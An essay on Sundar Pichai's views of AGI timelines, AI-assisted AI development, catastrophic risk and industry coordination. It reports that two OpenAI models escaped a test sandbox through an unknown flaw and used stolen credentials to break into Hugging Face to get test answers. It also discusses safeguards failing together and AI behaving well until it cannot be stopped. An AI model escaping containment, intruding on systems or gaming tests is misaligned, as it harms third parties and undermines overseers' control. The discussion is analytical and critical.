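The expected date of AGI matters because companies and governments need time to prepare. Google plans its data centers two to three years ahead, so Pichai has to guess what AI will be able to do by then. "The compute we have today is a function of decisions I made in 2024," he said in October 2026 (quoted in Dominguez, 2026, *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours*). A legislature that needs two years to pass a law and another to staff a regulator has the same problem, and would plan differently if it expected AI to match human researchers in 2028 rather than 2035.

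### AI that helps build AI

The date may depend most on recursive self-improvement. In 2025, according to the newsletter Forward Future, Pichai said Google was working on "recursive self-improving paradigms" and pointed to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes candidate algorithms, tests them, and builds on the best. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one component of Gemini's training software 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%.

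On October 20, 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz published an interview with Pichai on his Big Technology Podcast. Google had just released its flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, and Brin had said that its developers relied more than before on models to help build it. The fullest account is 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, in Chinese. Kantrowitz asked about Brin's remark and about recent cases of AI systems exceeding their authority. Pichai replied that self-improvement lies on a continuum and that Google is still quite far from the end state. For now, he said, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) work alongside human researchers at every stage of building a model.

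Others in the industry described a similar stage that summer, some in grander terms. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", but noted that humans still chose the research goals. It defined full recursive self-improvement as beginning when AI can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance.

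Pichai's answer may not be reassuring, because being far from the end state doesn't guarantee plenty of time if each improvement in the loop can make the next one come sooner. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Gemini, gave some reason to think this is happening. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent progress and faster release schedule, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He has an interest in making his laboratory sound fast, but his account makes it harder to treat the end state as a distant problem.

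Pichai told Kantrowitz that safety requires several layers of protection, including research on alignment, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Google also monitors models as they run, confines them to sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and gives business customers controls over what they deploy. He also wants common industry standards and independent evaluators, which he again compared to accounting rules and auditors.

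Layers of safeguards help a great deal if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. If the same trick defeats all of them, one in ten does. Self-improvement makes shared failures more likely, because a company that uses AI to build its models may also use it to write the monitors and test the sandboxes. Pichai's list shows that Google has several safeguards, but it matters more whether one flaw in its AI could defeat them all.

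### How much of Google's code does AI write?

Pichai has often used the share of Google's code that AI writes as a sign of progress. McKenna (2024) reported that it was more than a quarter of new code in October 2024. The following June, Pichai told Fridman that it was about 30%, and in April 2026 he put it at 75%, with engineers approving the results. When Kantrowitz asked for an update in October, Pichai gave no new percentage and called the number "meaningless", saying that AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch.

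He was right to drop it, because the percentage measures how much new code came from AI, not how difficult or useful the code was, or how much time engineers spent explaining the task and checking the result. When the share was about 30%, Google estimated that AI had increased its engineers' speed by only 10%. Pichai told Fridman that the 10% was the more important number, and that Google still planned to hire more engineers.

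In October he gave two other measures, both from Google's first four weeks with Argon. Code submissions rose 30%, and the rate of rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change, fell by about a third. 龙 reports the first figure as a rise in code sales, but 每经网's *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发，2027年算力难以锁定* (2026) says it was a rise in internal code submissions, which makes far more sense.

The two measures are more informative together, since a company could easily submit more code by accepting worse code. But four weeks is too short to catch faults that take months to appear. Submissions can also rise because agents split the same work into smaller pieces. Neither measure shows how much faster Google is discovering ways to build better AI. To show that, Google would have to publish something like how long its researchers take to reach a given improvement with and without AI.

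### Computing power for the frontier

Pichai was firmest with Kantrowitz about computing power, saying that having enough to invest in frontier research is "non-negotiable". Google allocates computing power to Google DeepMind first, then plans for its other businesses. Google Cloud is "forgoing short-term revenues" as a result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), and a new customer who wanted capacity for 2027 would find it "incredibly difficult" to get. Pichai did not say how much revenue Google was giving up.

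Pichai gives three reasons for staying at the frontier when smaller models are good enough for many products. A company at the frontier sees new abilities first and can prepare for them. Google's developers used Argon to solve problems that earlier models could not. The most important reason is that the best current model helps build the next one.

That last reason strengthens his 2024 argument for spending heavily. A small lead can grow if a better model speeds up work on its successor, so Pichai's belief in self-improvement gives Google more reason to hurry, even though he thinks the end state is far away.

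### Hassabis and Legg

Two of DeepMind's founders now give earlier dates than Pichai did. In October 2026, Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. In November, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

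Legg and Hassabis define AGI differently. Legg's minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can, and he expects AI that matches the most exceptional human thinking to take some years longer. Hassabis's definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. So Hassabis can give a later date than Legg without being less optimistic about AI.

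Pichai says that Hassabis defines AGI the same way he does. But Pichai's definition, taken at face value, is closer to Legg's standard, since hardly any human could pass the Einstein test. Pichai's date therefore looks late, because he expects an apparently easier target to be reached after 2030, while Hassabis expects to reach a harder one before then.

The most likely explanation is that Pichai's estimate is old. In mid-2025 he and Hassabis gave nearly the same answer, and Hassabis has since moved his forward by a year or more. Pichai has seen much of the same evidence and has put frontier research ahead of paying customers, so he may well have changed his mind too. He also has more reason than Hassabis to keep a new estimate to himself, because investors would hold him to it.

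## How likely does Pichai think an AI catastrophe is, and does his optimism hold up?

Pichai has avoided putting a number on p(doom). In June 2025 he said the underlying risk, the chance of catastrophe if people make no special effort to prevent it, was "actually pretty high". He is still an optimist because he expects people to make that effort once they see the danger.

### The pause letter and the "black box"

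In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who host the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork, asked Pichai whether Google would do it. He liked the spirit of the letter but saw no effective way to pause without governments. Roose suggested that he could simply email his engineers. According to *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023), Pichai replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?"

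Pichai was probably right that a pause by Google alone would have achieved little, since OpenAI was ahead and had no reason to wait. But that is a reason to ask governments to arrange a pause, as the letter's signers had done in case the companies could not agree on one quickly. Pichai instead called for regulation and more debate.

He also praised the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up voluntary rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The example is awkward for him because the biologists had already stopped their riskiest experiments, though no law required it. Stopping was easier for them than it would be for AI companies, since relatively few laboratories did this work and they were not racing to sell a product.

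When Roose asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, Pichai said it was within the "spectrum of possibilities" and gave no figure. The number of people who were worried gave him hope. He compared AI with climate change, reasoning that people would eventually work together on both because both affect everyone. Roose pointed out that Pichai seemed to want people to worry, yet their worry made him less worried. Pichai answered that not worrying about things is how people get them wrong.

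Two weeks later he told Scott Pelley of *60 Minutes* that AI kept him up at night. He said it could do great harm if deployed wrongly, and that society's institutions were adapting more slowly than the technology was changing. He described the models as partly a "black box", meaning that their developers can't always tell why they give a particular answer. Pelley asked why Google had released something it did not fully understand. Pichai said that nobody fully understands the human mind either. That is true, but people have thousands of years of experience with how people behave, and no single person can talk to millions of strangers at once, as a chatbot can.

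The same program started a dispute about a Google model's ability in Bengali. Pelley said in his narration that the model had adapted on its own to prompts in Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know". Google's James Manyika said that after a little prompting the model could translate all of Bengali. Some reports credited the Bengali claim to Pichai, whose "black box" remark came in the same segment, but he did not make it.

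Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired from its Ethical AI team two years earlier, pointed out that Google had trained the model, PaLM, on text that included Bengali. Bengali made up only a few hundredths of a percent of the text, but that was still roughly 200 million of its 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Google replied that it had never trained the model to translate. Learning to translate from ordinary text is a real example of an ability that developers did not plan. But *60 Minutes* left its viewers believing that the model had learned a language from nothing, which would be far stranger.

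### "Actually pretty high"

Pichai gave his fullest answer on p(doom) on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in an episode that PPC Land (2025) dates to June 5, 2025. Fridman put his own p(doom) at about 10% and asked for Pichai's, but Pichai didn't give a number. He said he had always thought people must work very hard to make AI turn out well. He also said that a large organization can achieve "pretty much anything" if its leaders align everyone's incentives, but that doing the same for all of humanity is much harder. But he argued that if p(doom) is high, everyone will at some point want to lower it, so the risk has a "self-modulating aspect".

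The episode's transcript gives two versions of Pichai's closing words, which differ on whether he thinks the risk is high. In the main text, he says he is optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios, thinks "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", and has a lot of faith in humanity rising to meet the moment. In the highlight at the start, he says "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The main text of a second transcript, *#471* (2026) on CEOInterviews.AI, matches the highlight.

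In the longer version, Pichai most likely broke off after "that doesn't mean" and started again. Reading it as one unbroken sentence reverses his meaning. He next said "but I have a lot of faith in humanity", and the "but" only makes sense if he had just admitted that the risk was high.

Windows Central reported in its headline that Pichai thought the probability of AI causing existential doom was "pretty high" but was counting on humanity to rally. The headline left out his qualifier "underlying", so readers could mistake his view of the risk before humanity responds for his p(doom). Pichai later told the BBC that no company would be immune, referring to an investment bubble, but some sites presented the remark as a warning of doom.

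Pichai described only the underlying risk, so his view is hard to compare with those of others in the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed some of their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction, and Musk has gone as high as 20%. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. People who give such figures usually mean the risk that remains after everyone has responded. Pichai's estimate of that remaining risk could be well above or well below theirs.

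### The self-correction argument

Pichai reasons that if the risk is high, people will notice it and all want to prevent it, because nobody gains from the end of civilization. He thinks people working towards a shared goal can solve almost any problem.

The chance of catastrophe depends heavily on how likely the response is to work. With a hypothetical underlying risk of 30%, a response with an 80% chance of working would leave a risk of 6% (20% of 30%), while one with a 30% chance would leave 21% (70% of 30%). Two people could therefore agree about the technology and still have very different p(doom) estimates because one trusts governments and companies more.

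"Self-modulating" is a bolder claim, since it means a greater danger produces a better response. In principle, a larger initial risk could even leave people safer. If a 10% risk worries hardly anyone, and the response has only a 20% chance of working, the remaining risk is 8%, which is more than the 6% in the first example. Drivers similarly slow down on an icy road, but only if they can see the ice. If people mistake a 30% risk for a 3% risk, they will make only the effort that a 3% risk calls for.

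Fridman added that AI might also protect civilization from other threats, such as wars over scarce resources, and Pichai agreed. This is a good reason to build advanced AI eventually, but it is a reason to hurry only if those threats are likely to strike during the few years of delay that a slower pace would cause.

### Would people see the danger in time?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. They found a previously unknown software flaw that let them onto the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

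The state lawmakers Bores and colleagues called such behavior a "warning shot". In Congress, Gottheimer cited break-ins by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and asked for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). These responses fit Pichai's argument, since a danger became visible while it was still small and people with power began to respond.

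However, Hugging Face, the victim, detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, even though OpenAI was in the best position to see the danger. The models also had a petty goal and left traces. A more capable system with worse aims would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. A Google DeepMind employee who goes by Xerxes similarly wrote that month that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the comment in his newsletter (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

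People can also disagree about what the same event means. Two months after the breach, Nikesh Arora, who runs the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, called the risk of extinction "extremely small", according to *‘Not everybody is going to pace themselves’* (Constantin, 2026). Arora knows more than most people about break-ins, and he is right that hacking one company is far less serious than ending civilization. But if informed people still disagree this much after a serious incident, Pichai can't assume that everyone will recognize a high risk, and the evidence that convinces the doubters may come too late to be useful.

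### Could rivals slow down together?

Pichai's comparison with a large organization weakens his argument. He can get Google's staff to cooperate because he decides what they work on and can replace them if they refuse, but nobody has that power over Google, OpenAI and the Chinese laboratories at once.

Shared fear doesn't remove the difficulty of coordinating. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described American AI leaders who increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary but felt that no lab could slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone stopped. Arora thought a slowdown "unrealistic" for much the same reason and doubted that the United States and China would coordinate.

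On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement on this problem, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. They warned that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools needed for a slowdown, such as ways to verify that every company is complying, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

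Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement. The best-known signers from Google DeepMind were Anca Dragan, its head of AI safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer. About 2% of staff at Google DeepMind, 3% at OpenAI and 10% at Anthropic signed, according to a rough early count that thezvi reprinted. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Neither Google nor Pichai appears to have taken a public position on it.

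Their silence is odd, because the statement is a request for what Pichai said was missing in 2023, a way for governments to make a slowdown possible. Google may have had legal reasons for caution, since American courts have found it to be an illegal monopolist in search and in advertising technology. Its lawyers therefore have reason to worry about anything that looks like an agreement with competitors. But asking the government to develop tools is not an agreement between companies, and endorsing the request would have carried little risk for Google.

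While he still ran Google DeepMind, Hassabis went further than Pichai. He proposed that developers share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the frontier laboratories could coordinate a slowdown, Semafor reported. Peers reported in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea of such a body. So rivals can agree on an institution, though no such body has yet told any of them to delay a product.

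Societies do sometimes deal with visible threats, and there are better examples to support Pichai's optimism than climate change, where emissions have mostly kept rising since governments signed their first treaty in 1992. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that caused it. Even bitter rivals sometimes cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they helped eradicate smallpox during the Cold War.

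The ozone case resembles AI in that only a few companies made most of the dangerous product. But those companies could sell substitutes, whereas an AI lab that gives up its best model has nothing equally valuable to sell. The ozone layer was also thinning over decades, so two years of negotiation was quick enough, but two years may be far too long if AI starts to improve itself rapidly.

### Does trust in a later response weaken effort now?

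If Pichai persuades people that humanity will rise to the occasion, they have less reason to act now. Companies can make the same mistake, each assuming that a general effort will come later and that it doesn't need to pay for one now. Roose's objection from 2023 applies here too. Pichai's argument works only if enough people still feel a need to act after hearing it.

According to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), Pichai said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out." Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro the following month but didn't publish a safety report until weeks later. British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and said the report had little detail about outside testing, according to Fortune (2025). Google DeepMind said it was keeping its public commitments. It had tested the model,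 but people were already using it before outsiders could judge the tests.

The pressure was just as clear in July 2026, days before the employees' statement, when Pichai told investors that Google needed Gemini 4 to compete at the next frontier (Southern, 2026, *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier*). Yet when Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon, two days after Pichai signed the September safety accord, it initially limited access to security experts and selected partners. The Israeli news site ynet covered the launch in גינזבורג (2026), *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*. The model could find and repair security holes by itself, so it could also help someone exploit them. Giving defenders a head start was a real precaution, but a much smaller sacrifice for Google than delaying the next model.

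OpenAI's behavior after the Hugging Face breach is the best test so far of how a company responds to a serious scare. It paused parts of its frontier work, but in early September it released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei also told CBS News (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*) that the pace was a sign the industry needed to slow down.

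Pichai was therefore right that visible danger would change what people say, and this happened faster than many pessimists expected. But the danger has had much less effect on how fast companies build AI. The response is less likely to work than his faith in humanity suggests, unless governments create a way to slow all the companies down before the next warning.

### Jobs, deepfakes and energy

Pichai talks more often about current or near-term harms. On *60 Minutes* he said that AI would affect "knowledge workers" such as writers, accountants, architects and software engineers. His example of a good outcome was a radiologist whose AI assistant picks out the most serious cases to review first. In November 2025 he told the BBC that some jobs would change and people would have to adapt, and that a chief executive's job might be one of the easier ones for AI to do one day.

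Manyika likewise rejects forecasts of mass job losses and expects most jobs to change rather than disappear, as Kanchwala reported. But an occupation can survive even if many of the people in it lose their jobs. If AI lets each radiologist read twice as many scans, hospitals will need half as many radiologists unless they order more scans.

Pichai warned in 2023 that anyone would soon be able to make a convincing deepfake video of him saying something he never said. He told Fridman that society needs an agreed way to disclose that a video is AI-generated, because otherwise people can't tell what is real. Google's main answer is SynthID, a watermark that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. In an image, it alters the pixels in a pattern that a detector can pick up but people can't see. In text, it slightly shifts which words the model generates, leaving a statistical trace that a detector looks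 for.

SynthID can show that a picture came from a model that uses it, but not that a picture is genuine, because a forger can choose a model without a watermark. A law requiring watermarks would leave forgers fewer such models, but anyone who runs an open model on their own computer could still switch the watermark off.

Google is partly responsible for the energy problem. In 2024 it reported that its greenhouse gas emissions had risen 48% since 2019, largely because of its data centers and suppliers. Pichai acknowledged to the BBC that AI's energy needs were "immense" and had slowed Alphabet's progress on its climate goals. New data centers also face local opposition and can wait years for a connection to the grid.

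One of Google's long-term answers is to put data centers in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant. By October 2026 it had sent test chips into space and was waiting for the first sign that they worked, according to 龙. Pichai expects such technology to be useful in 10 to 20 years, so it won't help people who live near a data center today.

Pichai takes public anxiety about AI seriously. On Hard Fork he said that many people were very concerned, "and rightfully so", and that he would never dismiss their concerns. He has felt some of this unease himself, telling Fridman that it was inspiring but "a little bit unsettling" to see the picture come together in what Google's video model produced when it was 30% trained, then 60%. His own argument also gives him a reason to respect the anxiety, because he is counting on a response that people won't press for if they stop worrying.
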